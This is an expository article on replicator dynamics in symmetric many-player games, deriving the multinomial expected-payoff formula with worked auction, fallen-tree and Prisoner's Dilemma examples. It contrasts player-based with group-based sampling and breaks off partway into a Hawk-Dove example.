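# Replicator dynamics in symmetric games with many players and randomly sampled groups

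## Symmetric games with many players and the populations that play them

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of strategies changes over time in a large population whose members repeatedly play games with one another. It began in biology, where payoffs represent reproductive success. Animals that do well in contests over food or mates leave more offspring, which behave as their parents did. Economists later applied the same models to people who drop a poor strategy and copy a better one. The basic model of these changes is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its users earn more than the population average and shrinks when they earn less. According to Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the equation can describe either natural selection or the imitation of successful opponents.

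Most of the classic models have individuals meet in pairs, but many real interactions involve more than two parties, such as animals hunting in a pack, birds nesting in a colony, or bidders at an auction. In the many-player version of the theory, individuals from a very large population meet in randomly formed groups of n, and each group plays the same game. A strategy spreads or declines according to the average payoff to its users over all the groups they might join. This average depends on the payoffs of the game and on the make-up of the population, which determines how likely each kind of group is.

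### Payoffs that depend on counts

A pure strategy is one definite way of playing a game, such as "help" or "stay at home". A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among the pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Once every player has chosen, each receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call a game anonymous if all players have the same strategies to choose from and each player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many of the others play each strategy. An anonymous game is symmetric if the payoff rule is also the same for every player, so that payoffs don't depend on who the players are. Some group interactions don't meet this condition. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the example of lionesses hunting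 in Etosha National Park. Some drive the prey from the flanks while others lie in ambush, and the hunt succeeds more often when each lioness has her preferred position, so success depends on which lionesses take each position and not only on how many do.

Four payoffs describe a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, A and B. The focal player is the one who receives the payoff, and the payoff's subscript gives the number of co-players who use A.

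| Focal player uses | Co-player uses A | Co-player uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $a_1$ | $a_0$ |
| B | $b_1$ | $b_0$ |

In Sandholm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, A stands for cooperating and B for defecting, with $a_1 = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $b_1 = 3$ and $b_0 = 1$. A defector earns more than a cooperator against either kind of opponent, although two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

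A third player adds a column, because the focal player now has two co-players and zero, one or two of them may use A.

| Focal player uses | Both co-players use A | One uses A, one uses B | Both use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $a_2$ | $a_1$ | $a_0$ |
| B | $b_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_0$ |

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a road shared by three neighbours, and clearing it takes at least two people. A clear road is worth 3 to each neighbour, and helping lowers a neighbour's payoff by 1. If A means helping, then $a_2 = 2$, $a_1 = 2$ and $a_0 = -1$, since a lone helper loses 1 and the road stays blocked. A neighbour who stays at home gets $b_2 = 3$ if the other two help, and $b_1 = b_0 = 0$ otherwise.

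The middle column covers two arrangements, since the first co-player may use A and the second B, or the reverse. In a symmetric game, both arrangements give the same payoff. Gokhale and Traulsen show that when the payoffs differ, a modeller can still get a table of this form if groups form at random, by weighting each arrangement's payoff by how often the arrangement occurs. This method fails in a structured population, where individuals meet some partners more often than others.

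### The count payoff table

With more strategies, a count payoff table is a convenient way to record a symmetric game. It has one row for each group profile, meaning each way of dividing the n players among the m strategies. The row gives the payoff to every strategy that somebody in the group uses. In one example, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what she has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The three pure strategies are the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. No simple formula gives the payoffs, so Wellman and colleagues simulated the auction 10,000 times and averaged the results.

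| Bidders at 0.3 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
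| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

The counts in a row include the focal player, so her co-players are those left after removing her from the row. The second row has two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.5. In that row, a bidder at 0.3 earns 44.7 against one co-player at 0.3 and one at 0.5, and the bidder at 0.5 earns 44.2 against two co-players at 0.3.

For this auction, a full list of which player uses which strategy would need $3^3 = 27$ entries, while the count table needs ten rows. With $n$ players and $m$ strategies, the full list has $m^n$ entries and the count table has $\binom{n+m-1}{n}$ rows. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives the example of six players and three strategies, where the table has 28 rows and the full list has $3^6 = 729$ entries. Walsh and colleagues introduced the table in 2002, under the name heuristic payoff table, in work on simulated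 pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. For twenty agents, the table has 231 rows and the full list has about 3.5 billion entries.

### Population states and random co-players

The payoffs describe what happens inside a group. Which groups form depends on the population state, the list $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_m)$ of the shares of the population that use each pure strategy. The set of all such lists, with nonnegative shares that sum to 1, is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle is a population with a single strategy, each side contains the populations missing at least one strategy, and the interior contains those with all three. Broom, Cannings and Vickers (1997), in *Multi-Player Matrix Games*, use an equilateral triangle of height 1, in which a point's distance from the side opposite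 a corner is the share of that corner's strategy.

*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) points out that a state can be read in two ways. In the first, each individual always plays one pure strategy, and $x_i$ is the proportion of individuals of type i. In the second, individuals may randomise, and $x_i$ is the overall frequency of strategy i in play; in the simplest case, everybody uses the mixed strategy x. A focal player's average payoff is the same in both populations, because each co-player she meets uses strategy i with probability $x_i$. Broom and colleagues therefore treat the two readings as interchangeable, except when they study change over time. The exception matters for replicator dynamics because a population of identical randomisers has no differences for selection to act on. The replicator equation normally describes a population of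 pure types.

The probability of meeting a given set of co-players depends on the shares of the strategies in the population. Suppose strategies A, B and C have shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a focal player meets two co-players. The first uses A with probability 0.5. Since the population is very large, removing one individual does not change the shares, so the second also uses A with probability 0.5, independently of the first. The focal player therefore meets two A players with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One A and one B can occur in either order, each with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.30.

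| Co-players | Possible orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.20 |
| B and B | 1 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.12 |
| C and C | 1 | 0.04 |

This is a multinomial distribution. For n − 1 co-players, of whom $k_1$ use the first strategy, $k_2$ the second and so on, the probability of the composition $k = (k_1, \ldots, k_m)$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{(n-1)!}{k_1!\,k_2!\cdots k_m!}\; x_1^{k_1} x_2^{k_2}\cdots x_m^{k_m}.$$

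The fraction counts the orders in which the composition can arise, and the product of shares is the probability of each order. With two strategies, the formula becomes the binomial distribution. If x is the share of A, exactly k of the n − 1 co-players use A with probability $\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}$. For example, if we group B and C in the table above as "not A", both co-players use A with probability 0.25, exactly one does with probability 0.50, and neither does with probability 0.25.

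### The replicator equation for pairs

In a two-player game there is a single co-player, who uses strategy j with probability $x_j$. If $u_{ij}$ is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, the expected payoff of strategy i is

$$\pi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The mean payoff $\bar\pi$ is the average of these values, weighted by the shares. The replicator equation then reads

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}),$$

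where $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes. In words, the proportional growth rate of a strategy's share equals the strategy's payoff minus the population's mean payoff. With two strategies the equation simplifies to $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$, where x is again the share of A.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, when half the population cooperates and half defects, cooperators have an expected payoff of 1 and defectors 2, so the mean is 1.5. The share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25. This share keeps falling because defectors earn more whatever their share of the population.

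### From pairs to groups

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the field's central static concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), in 1973. An ESS does better than any rare deviation from it. Taylor and Jonker added the dynamics five years later, and Schuster and Sigmund gave them the name "replicator", which they borrowed from Dawkins. Taylor and Jonker let the payoff of a strategy be a function of the population state, so their equation is not limited to pairwise contests. They treated games with a payoff matrix, where this function is linear, as one important class. To apply the equation to larger groups, only the calculation of $\pi_i$ has to change.

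Palm (1984), in *Evolutionary stable strategies and game dynamics for n-person games*, extended the ESS and the game dynamics from two persons to n. Few biologists followed. In 1989 Haigh and Cannings published a many-player war of attrition, a contest in which whoever waits longest wins the prize. Broom (2003), in *The use of multiplayer game theory in the modelling of biological populations*, describes it as the earliest application of a multiplayer game to a biological setting. Broom, Cannings and Vickers began the systematic study of symmetric games with randomly chosen opponents in 1997, and attributed the long neglect of such games to their complexity. W. D. Hamilton had made the same complaint, comparing many-person games to "sea-sickness" and two-person games to "a headache". In 2003 Broom knew of only two cases in which evolutionary modellers had used games where more than two players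 decide simultaneously.

Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019), in *Chris Cannings*, recall that the 1997 paper showed that a basic two-player theorem about which ESSs can occur together in one game already fails with three players. Gokhale and Traulsen returned to the subject in 2010, with results for any number of players and strategies in infinite populations, and for two strategies in finite ones.

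A group interaction can sometimes be replaced exactly by a suitable set of pairwise ones. This works when every additional contributor among the co-players raises a player's payoff by the same amount. The average payoff then depends only on the average number of contributors she meets, (n − 1)x, and a two-player matrix can reproduce it at every population state. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, construct such a matrix for the linear public goods game, in which contributions go into a pot that the whole group shares. They find no meaningful two-player equivalent when each further contribution adds more than the last, or when each adds less.

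The neighbours and their fallen tree show what goes wrong. The second helper makes all the difference, while the first and the third add nothing. The probabilities of meeting two, one or no helpers come from the binomial distribution, and they give these average payoffs:

| Share of helpers (x) | Average payoff to helping | Average payoff to staying at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.43 | 0.03 | −0.46 |
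| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.97 | 2.43 | −0.46 |

Helping does worse than not helping when helpers are rare, because a helper is usually alone, and when helpers are common, because the others will probably clear the road anyway. It does better in between. No two-player game with fixed payoffs can produce this pattern, because its payoff difference, $(a_1 - b_1)x + (a_0 - b_0)(1-x)$, is linear in x, and a linear function that is negative at 0.1 and at 0.9 is negative everywhere between them. For three players the difference is a quadratic, which can cross zero twice.

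Genetics provides an example that doesn't involve cooperation. Gokhale and Traulsen treat the alleles (the variants of a gene) as players. Two parents carry two copies each, so the game has four players. Under ordinary Mendelian inheritance, the average payoffs are linear in the allele frequencies, and a two-player matrix is enough. The *Medea* allele of the flour beetle makes the payoffs nonlinear. If a mother carries it, each of her offspring with two ordinary copies dies with probability t. Let x be the frequency of *Medea*, let ω be the fitness of an offspring with one copy of each allele, and let an offspring with two ordinary copies have a fitness of 1 when its mother does not carry *Medea*. The average payoff to the ordinary allele is then $\omega x + (1 - tx)(1 - x)$, which contains a term in $x^2$. A two-player matrix could reproduce this payoff only if its entries changed with x.

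## The expected payoff of a pure strategy

To apply the replicator equation to a game, we need the expected payoff $\pi_i(x)$ of each pure strategy $i$ at each population state $x$. In a two-player game, this is an average over the strategies the co-player might use, while in an $n$-player game it is an average over the possible combinations of strategies among the $n - 1$ co-players.

### Deriving the formula

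Fix the strategy i of the focal player, and imagine filling the other n − 1 places in her group one at a time. Each place goes to an individual drawn at random from the population. Duong and Han (2024), in *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, start from the full ordered list of the co-players' strategies. Say that the first co-player uses strategy $j_1$, the second uses $j_2$, and so on. Since the draws are independent, this list has probability $x_{j_1} x_{j_2} \cdots x_{j_{n-1}}$. If the focal player then earns $\alpha_i(j_1, \ldots, j_{n-1})$, her expected payoff is the sum over all possible lists:

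$$\pi_i(x) = \sum_{j_1, \ldots, j_{n-1}} x_{j_1} \cdots x_{j_{n-1}}\; \alpha_i(j_1, \ldots, j_{n-1}).$$

The sum has $m^{n-1}$ terms. For the twenty agents and three strategies of the early pricing and bidding studies, that is more than a billion, but most of the terms are repeats. In a symmetric game, the payoff depends only on the composition k, so we can write it as $a_i(k)$. The product of shares also depends only on k, because the order of the factors doesn't matter. It equals $x_1^{k_1} \cdots x_m^{k_m}$ for every list in which $k_1$ co-players use the first strategy, $k_2$ the second, and so on. All lists with the same composition therefore contribute the same amount, so we only need to count how many lists have each composition.

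There are (n − 1)! ways to arrange n − 1 co-players in a row. Swapping two co-players who use the same strategy leaves the list of strategies unchanged, so this figure counts each list $k_1!\,k_2!\cdots k_m!$ times. Four co-players of whom two use A, one uses B and one uses C can produce 4!/(2! 1! 1!) = 12 different lists. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, call this number the "repetitions" of a composition. Multiplying it by the probability of one list and by the payoff, and then adding up over compositions, gives

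$$\pi_i(x) = \sum_{k} \frac{(n-1)!}{k_1!\,k_2!\cdots k_m!}\; x_1^{k_1} x_2^{k_2}\cdots x_m^{k_m}\; a_i(k).$$

The sum runs over all lists of m nonnegative whole numbers that add up to n − 1. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) counts these lists by treating the co-players as identical balls and the strategies as boxes, which gives $\binom{n+m-2}{n-1}$. With four co-players and three strategies, there are 15 lists. In the game with twenty agents, the number of terms falls from a billion to 210.

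The weights in the formula describe only the co-players. The focal player's strategy is given, so the share $x_i$ matters only because some of her co-players may also use strategy i. Even a strategy nobody uses therefore has an expected payoff, which is what its first user would earn. A second formula in the survey by Wellman and colleagues instead weights whole groups of n players, and it generally gives different values.

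Wiedenbeck and Brinkman use the same formula to find equilibria of games with a fixed set of players. In their setting, x is a mixed strategy that all the opponents follow, and $\pi_i(x)$ is what one player would get by deviating alone to the pure strategy i, so computer scientists call it a "deviation payoff".

Two special cases are already familiar. When n = 2, a composition consists of a single co-player, who uses some strategy j. The multinomial coefficient is 1, the product of shares is just $x_j$, and the formula becomes $\pi_i = \sum_j u_{ij} x_j$, the product of the payoff matrix and the vector of shares. When m = 2, the number k of co-players who use A fixes the whole composition, and the formula becomes a binomial sum:

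$$\pi_A(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k} x^k (1-x)^{n-1-k}\, a_k ,$$

with $b_k$ in place of $a_k$ for strategy B. For three players this is $\pi_A = a_2x^2 + 2a_1x(1-x) + a_0(1-x)^2$. The neighbours with the fallen tree had $a_2 = a_1 = 2$ and $a_0 = -1$, so helping has an expected payoff of $-3x^2 + 6x - 1$. Staying at home pays only when both of the others help, and its expected payoff is $3x^2$.

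### The auction worked through

The auction with three bidders shows the calculation for three strategies. Suppose that 50% of the population bids the fraction 0.3, 30% bids 0.5 and 20% bids 0.7. The six possible pairs of co-players have the probabilities worked out earlier for these shares. The payoffs come from the count payoff table, whose rows include the focal bidder.

| Co-players | Probability | Payoff to a focal bidder at 0.3 | Payoff to a focal bidder at 0.5 | Payoff to a focal bidder at 0.7 |
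|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.12 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |
| Expected payoff | | 42.53 | 39.34 | 26.50 |

Each entry in the bottom row is the sum of the payoffs above it, each multiplied by the probability of its row. For a bidder at 0.3, this is

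$$0.25(51.5) + 0.30(44.7) + 0.20(39.8) + 0.09(36.9) + 0.12(32.0) + 0.04(28.0) = 42.53.$$

The mean payoff is 0.5 × 42.53 + 0.3 × 39.34 + 0.2 × 26.50 = 38.37.

Wellman and colleagues point out that 0.3 is not always the best reply. A bidder does better at 0.5 than at 0.3 if her co-players bid 0.5 and 0.7, or if both bid 0.7. At these population shares she meets such a pair only 16% of the time, so 0.3 has the higher expected payoff. Bidding 0.5 still earns more than the population mean, because the bidders at 0.7 lower the mean.

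### A polynomial in the shares

If we leave the shares as variables, the expected payoff of bidding 0.3 is

$$\pi_{0.3} = 51.5x_1^2 + 89.4x_1x_2 + 79.6x_1x_3 + 36.9x_2^2 + 64.0x_2x_3 + 28.0x_3^2 ,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The mixed terms carry double weight because each mixed pair can occur in two orders. Every term contains two shares, one for each co-player. With n − 1 co-players every term contains n − 1 shares, so $\pi_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. The mean payoff multiplies each $\pi_i$ by one more share, and its degree is at most n.

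The degree can be lower, because the shares sum to 1 and terms may cancel. Suppose that a player in a group of three earns 1 for each co-player who uses A. Her expected payoff is $2x^2 + 2x(1-x)$, in which the quadratic terms cancel, leaving $2x$.

The formula is linear in the payoffs, so doubling every payoff doubles every $\pi_i$. Adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to every $\pi_i$, since the probabilities of the compositions sum to 1, and leaves the differences between strategies unchanged. An error in one payoff is weighted by the probability of its composition. If the simulated payoff of 44.7 in the auction were too high by 1, the expected payoff of bidding 0.3 would be too high by 0.30 at the shares above, because a bidder at 0.3 faces that pair of co-players 30% of the time. The error would have no effect at a state where nobody bids 0.5.

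The formula is generally not linear in the shares when a group has more than two players. When the share of helpers among the neighbours doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected payoff of staying at home quadruples from 0.12 to 0.48, because a neighbour who stays at home benefits only when two other people both help.

### Average payoff and payoff at the average

A focal player meets $(n-1)x_j$ users of strategy j on average, but her payoff against a group with exactly this average composition generally differs from her expected payoff, so the sum is still needed. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, note that in many evolutionary models, which biologists call "playing the field", an individual's payoff depends on an average property of the population or the group. They contrast these models with collective action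 in groups of moderate size, where one person's change of behaviour can cause a large jump in everybody else's payoff.

The fallen tree is a case of the second kind. If half the population helps, a neighbour meets one helper and one non-helper on average. Against that pair, helping yields 2 and staying at home yields 0. The true expected payoffs are 1.25 and 0.75, so the advantage of helping is 0.5, not 2. The average pair occurs only half the time. In a quarter of cases both co-players stay at home and a helper's effort is wasted, and in another quarter both help and her help isn't needed.

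The direction of the error depends on how the payoff curves as the number of helpers among the co-players rises. A helper's payoffs are −1, 2 and 2 with zero, one and two helping co-players, so the first adds 3 and the second adds nothing. Because successive gains shrink, bad draws lower the payoff more than good draws raise it, and the expected payoff is below the payoff at the average. For a neighbour who stays at home, the payoffs are 0, 0 and 3. Here successive gains grow, so the expected payoff is above the payoff at the average. Both are instances of Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with its value at the average.

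If the payoff is a straight-line function of the counts, the two calculations agree at every population state. Wang and colleagues treat this case separately. In the notation used here, suppose $a_i(k) = c_i + \sum_j b_{ij}k_j$, so that each co-player using strategy j adds a fixed amount $b_{ij}$ to the focal player's payoff. The average of $k_j$ is $(n-1)x_j$, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

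$$\pi_i(x) = c_i + (n-1)\sum_j b_{ij}x_j .$$

This equals the payoff at the average composition. The two are also equal in a population with a single strategy, whatever the payoffs, because only one composition can occur.

A small change in the rules can make the expected payoff differ from the payoff against the average composition, as in two models of punishment that Wang and colleagues analyse. Both add punishers to a public goods game. Under peer punishment, a defector pays a fine β for each punisher among her co-players. In groups of five where a quarter of the population punishes, she meets one punisher on average, so her expected fine is β. Under pool punishment, the punishers finance a common fund, and a defector pays a single fine β if at least one co-player is a punisher. She would again pay β against the average composition, but the probability that none of her four co-players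 is a punisher is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, so her expected fine is about 0.68β.

The gap can be wider when a benefit depends on a threshold. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a public project that may fail, in which case everyone in the group loses L. Each defector multiplies the project's chance of survival by a factor ρ < 1. Ordinary cooperators contribute only to the project. Protective cooperators also contribute an extra amount e towards protection, as a country might when it helps build an epidemic surveillance network. Protection lowers the probability of failure by a fraction ω, but only if the group contains at least M protective cooperators.

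A focal player who considers paying for protection makes a difference only when exactly M − 1 of her co-players already pay for it. The advantage of protective over ordinary cooperation is therefore $L\omega\Psi - e$, where Ψ is the probability that she completes the quorum and that the group would have failed without protection. Li and colleagues reduce the multinomial sum for Ψ to a short expression. With $x_C$, $x_D$ and $x_S$ as the shares of ordinary cooperators, defectors and protective cooperators, it reads

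$$\Psi = \binom{n-1}{M-1}\,x_S^{M-1}\left[(1-x_S)^{n-M} - (x_C+\rho x_D)^{n-M}\right].$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which M − 1 co-players are protective, and the power of $x_S$ is the probability that they all are. The first term in the brackets is the probability that none of the other n − M co-players is protective. The second term subtracts the cases in which the project would have survived anyway.

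In an example with groups of five, a quorum of three and ρ = 0.5, the population has 25% ordinary cooperators, 25% defectors and 50% protective cooperators. The average set of co-players is then one ordinary cooperator, one defector and two protective cooperators. With these co-players, the focal player would certainly complete the quorum, and the group would otherwise fail with probability 0.5, so Ψ would be 0.5. The formula instead gives 0.164. If e lies between 0.164ωL and 0.5ωL, using the average composition leads to the wrong conclusion that protective cooperation does better than ordinary cooperation.

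With a quorum of two or more, the factor $x_S^{M-1}$ is close to zero when protective cooperators are rare. Li and colleagues accordingly find that more effective protection does not help protective cooperators gain a foothold in a population of defectors, since a lone protective cooperator can't activate the protection.

A linear shortcut still works well for some games. In the auction, the average pair of co-players would consist of 1 bidder at 0.3, 0.6 of a bidder at 0.5 and 0.4 of a bidder at 0.7, and the table has no row for such a pair. If payoffs were linear, it would be enough to look up the payoffs against two co-players at 0.3, two at 0.5 and two at 0.7, and weight them by the shares. This treats the co-players as a bloc that makes a single choice. Wellman and colleagues call this replacement of a many-player game by a two-player one the "twins reduction".

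| Game and strategy | Bloc shortcut | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, bid 0.3 | 42.42 | 42.53 |
| Auction, bid 0.5 | 39.12 | 39.34 |
| Auction, bid 0.7 | 26.53 | 26.50 |
| Fallen tree, help (x = 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Fallen tree, stay at home (x = 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The shortcut is accurate for the auction because the payoffs are nearly linear. Replacing one co-player at 0.3 with one at 0.5 lowers the payoff of a bidder at 0.3 by 6.8, and replacing the second lowers it by another 7.8. For the fallen tree, the shortcut ranks the two strategies in the wrong order. Co-players acting as a bloc either clear the road without the focal neighbour or leave her to fail alone, so the shortcut omits the case in which her help is decisive.

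### Payoffs that depend on positions

The derivation above used symmetry to merge ordered lists. In games where order matters, such as the lionesses' hunt, the ordered sum still holds, and random grouping allows the lists to be merged differently.

Suppose that a focal player using A has one co-player on her left and one on her right. She earns 6 if the left one uses A and the right one B, and 2 if it is the other way round. With a share x of A players, the first arrangement has probability x(1 − x) and the second has probability (1 − x)x, which is the same. Together they contribute

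$$6x(1-x) + 2(1-x)x = 2x(1-x)\times 4 .$$

In a symmetric game where the focal player always earns 4 from one A and one B, such pairs would contribute as much to her expected payoff as they do in the first game, at every value of x. The two games therefore have the same replicator equation, although no focal player in the first game ever earns 4 from such a pair.

The same argument works for any number of players and strategies. All lists with composition k have the same probability, so only the sum of their payoffs matters. Duong and Han use that sum as the coefficient of $x_1^{k_1}\cdots x_m^{k_m}$. Dividing it by the number of lists gives an average payoff, which can serve as $a_i(k)$ in the formula for symmetric games. If the focal player's own position affects her payoff, the average must also cover her possible positions. This is valid as long as her strategy doesn't influence her position,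 so it fails if individuals choose positions according to their strategies.

In a structured population, lists with the same composition can have different probabilities. Wang and colleagues study populations in which every individual has the same number of neighbours and organises a game with all of them. Each individual therefore also plays in her neighbours' games, where her co-players are the organiser and the organiser's other neighbours. Players of the same type tend to cluster. When the game only weakly influences whom people copy and each individual has four neighbours, a neighbour of an A player uses A with probability (2x + 1)/3, and a neighbour of a B player uses A with probability 2x/3.

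When x = 0.5 and a neighbour organises the game, an A player faces an organiser who uses A and a given other co-player who uses B with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The reverse arrangement has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. This difference doesn't matter in the model of Wang and colleagues, where payoffs depend only on counts. But if the organiser's strategy had a special effect on the payoff, and the two arrangements gave payoffs of 6 and 2, their weighted average would be 4.67 instead of 4. The average would also change with the population state. At x = 0.9, the first arrangement is about 1.6 times as likely as the second, instead of twice as likely. No fixed number can therefore replace the two payoffs, which is why Gokhale and Traulsen restrict the reduction to groups that form at random.

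### The premises

The formula rests on five assumptions. Papers in the field often compress the first three into a phrase such as "an infinite, well-mixed population".

- The population is infinite, so forming a group does not change the shares. In their 2014 review, Gokhale and Traulsen call this an approximation. In a finite population, the binomial distribution gives way to the hypergeometric, which describes draws without replacement.
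- The draws are independent. Without this, the probability of a list of co-players would not be the product of their strategies' shares. Friends who join groups together would violate it even if the population were infinite.
- Co-players come from the same distribution whatever the focal player's strategy. The weights in the formula carry no subscript i, so an A player and a B player face the same odds of each composition. The clustered populations of Wang and colleagues break this rule.
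- All groups have the same size n. If sizes varied, the expected payoff would be an average over sizes as well as compositions.
- Fitness, the rate at which a strategy reproduces or attracts imitators, equals the average payoff. Gokhale and Traulsen adopt this as a working assumption and note that the true relation depends on the setting. An individual who plays only once may be lucky or unlucky in her co-players. In an infinite population, luck averages out over all the users of a strategy, so the strategy as a whole earns $\pi_i(x)$ even if each user plays a single game.

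## Sampling a player versus sampling a group

The formula derived above fixes one player's strategy and draws her n − 1 co-players at random. Some researchers who work with count payoff tables instead draw all n players at once. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* computes the expected payoffs for the replicator equation this way. Using the second formula instead of the first can shift the calculated equilibrium or give one that the population does not have.

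The group-based formula starts from the probability that a randomly formed group has the profile $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_m)$:

$$Q(c) = \frac{n!}{c_1!\,c_2!\cdots c_m!}\; x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2}\cdots x_m^{c_m}.$$

Let $v_i(c)$ be the payoff in row c of the table to each user of strategy i. The formula averages this payoff over all the rows in which somebody uses i:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\sum_{c:\,c_i \ge 1} Q(c)\, v_i(c)}{1-(1-x_i)^n}.$$

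The denominator is the probability that a group of n contains at least one user of i. Rows without strategy i have no payoff for i, so *A Generalised Method* divides by this probability to make the probabilities of the other rows sum to 1.

The result is the average payoff to strategy i in a randomly chosen group, among the groups that contain it. The replicator equation needs the average payoff to a randomly chosen user of i. The two averages differ for the same reason that average class size depends on whether we average over classes or over pupils. In a school with one class of 10 and one class of 30, the average is 20 over classes but 25 over pupils, because most pupils are in the larger class.

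Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretical Analysis for General Multiplayer Asymmetric Games*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma to point out the discrepancy. In their version, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. If half the population cooperates, 100 random pairs split, on average, as follows.

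| Type of pair | Pairs | Cooperators | Payoff to each cooperator | Defectors | Payoff to each defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 25 | 50 | 3 | 0 | – |
| One of each | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Two defectors | 25 | 0 | – | 50 | 1 |

Half of the 100 cooperators earn 3 and half earn nothing, so a cooperator earns 1.5 on average. The group-based formula averages over the 75 pairs that contain a cooperator. Cooperators earn 3 in only 25 of these pairs, so the formula gives 1. For defectors, the correct value is 3, but the formula gives 11/3. Weighted by the shares, the group-based values also give the wrong population mean, 2.33 instead of the 2.25 that the players in the table earn on average.

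Zhang and colleagues correct the calculation by fixing the focal player's strategy before counting the possible groups, which leads back to the co-player formula.

### Weighting each group by its users

The group-based formula counts a group once, however many users of i it contains. To repair it, we weight each group by $c_i$, the number of users, and divide by the average number of users in a group, which is $nx_i$:

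$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n x_i}\sum_{c} c_i\, Q(c)\, v_i(c).$$

To see why this works, take a group with at least one user of i and remove one of them, the focal player. The remaining n − 1 players form a co-player composition k, and $v_i(c)$ is the payoff $a_i(k)$. Multiplying the multinomial coefficient by $c_i$ cancels one factor of $c_i!$:

$$c_i\,\frac{n!}{c_1!\cdots c_i!\cdots c_m!} = n\,\frac{(n-1)!}{c_1!\cdots (c_i-1)!\cdots c_m!}.$$

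The fraction on the right is the number of orders in which the co-players can appear. The product of shares in Q(c) has one more factor $x_i$ than the product for the co-players alone. Together, these give $c_i\,Q(c) = n x_i\,P(k)$, where P(k) is the probability of the co-player composition. Dividing by $nx_i$ gives the co-player formula. For the cooperators above, the corrected calculation is (2 × 0.25 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 × 0)/(2 × 0.5) = 1.5.

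Without the weights, groups with many users of i count for too little, and groups with few count for too much. The group-based formula therefore undervalues a strategy that does better when more of the group uses it, and overvalues one that does worse. The exact error is

$$\pi_i - g_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,\, v_i(c) \mid c_i \ge 1)}{\operatorname{E}[c_i \mid c_i \ge 1]},$$

where the covariance in the numerator is positive if the payoff tends to rise with the number of users, and the denominator is the average number of users in groups that have any. For the cooperators, the covariance is 2/3 and the average number is 4/3, which accounts for the missing 0.5. Cooperators do better with cooperators and defectors do worse with defectors, so the formula exaggerates the advantage of defecting. It still ranks the two strategies correctly in this game.

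### Rest points that move or appear

The ranking can also change. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for food. A Hawk fights and a Dove retreats from a fight. Suppose two Hawks earn −1 each, two Doves earn 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove earns 2 while the Dove earns 0. If x is the share of Hawks, the correct payoffs are $\pi_H = 2 - 3x$ and $\pi_D = 1 - x$. They are equal at x = 0.5, which is a rest point, a state at which no share changes. The group-based formula gives

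$$g_H = \frac{4-5x}{2-x}, \qquad g_D = \frac{1-x}{1+x}.$$

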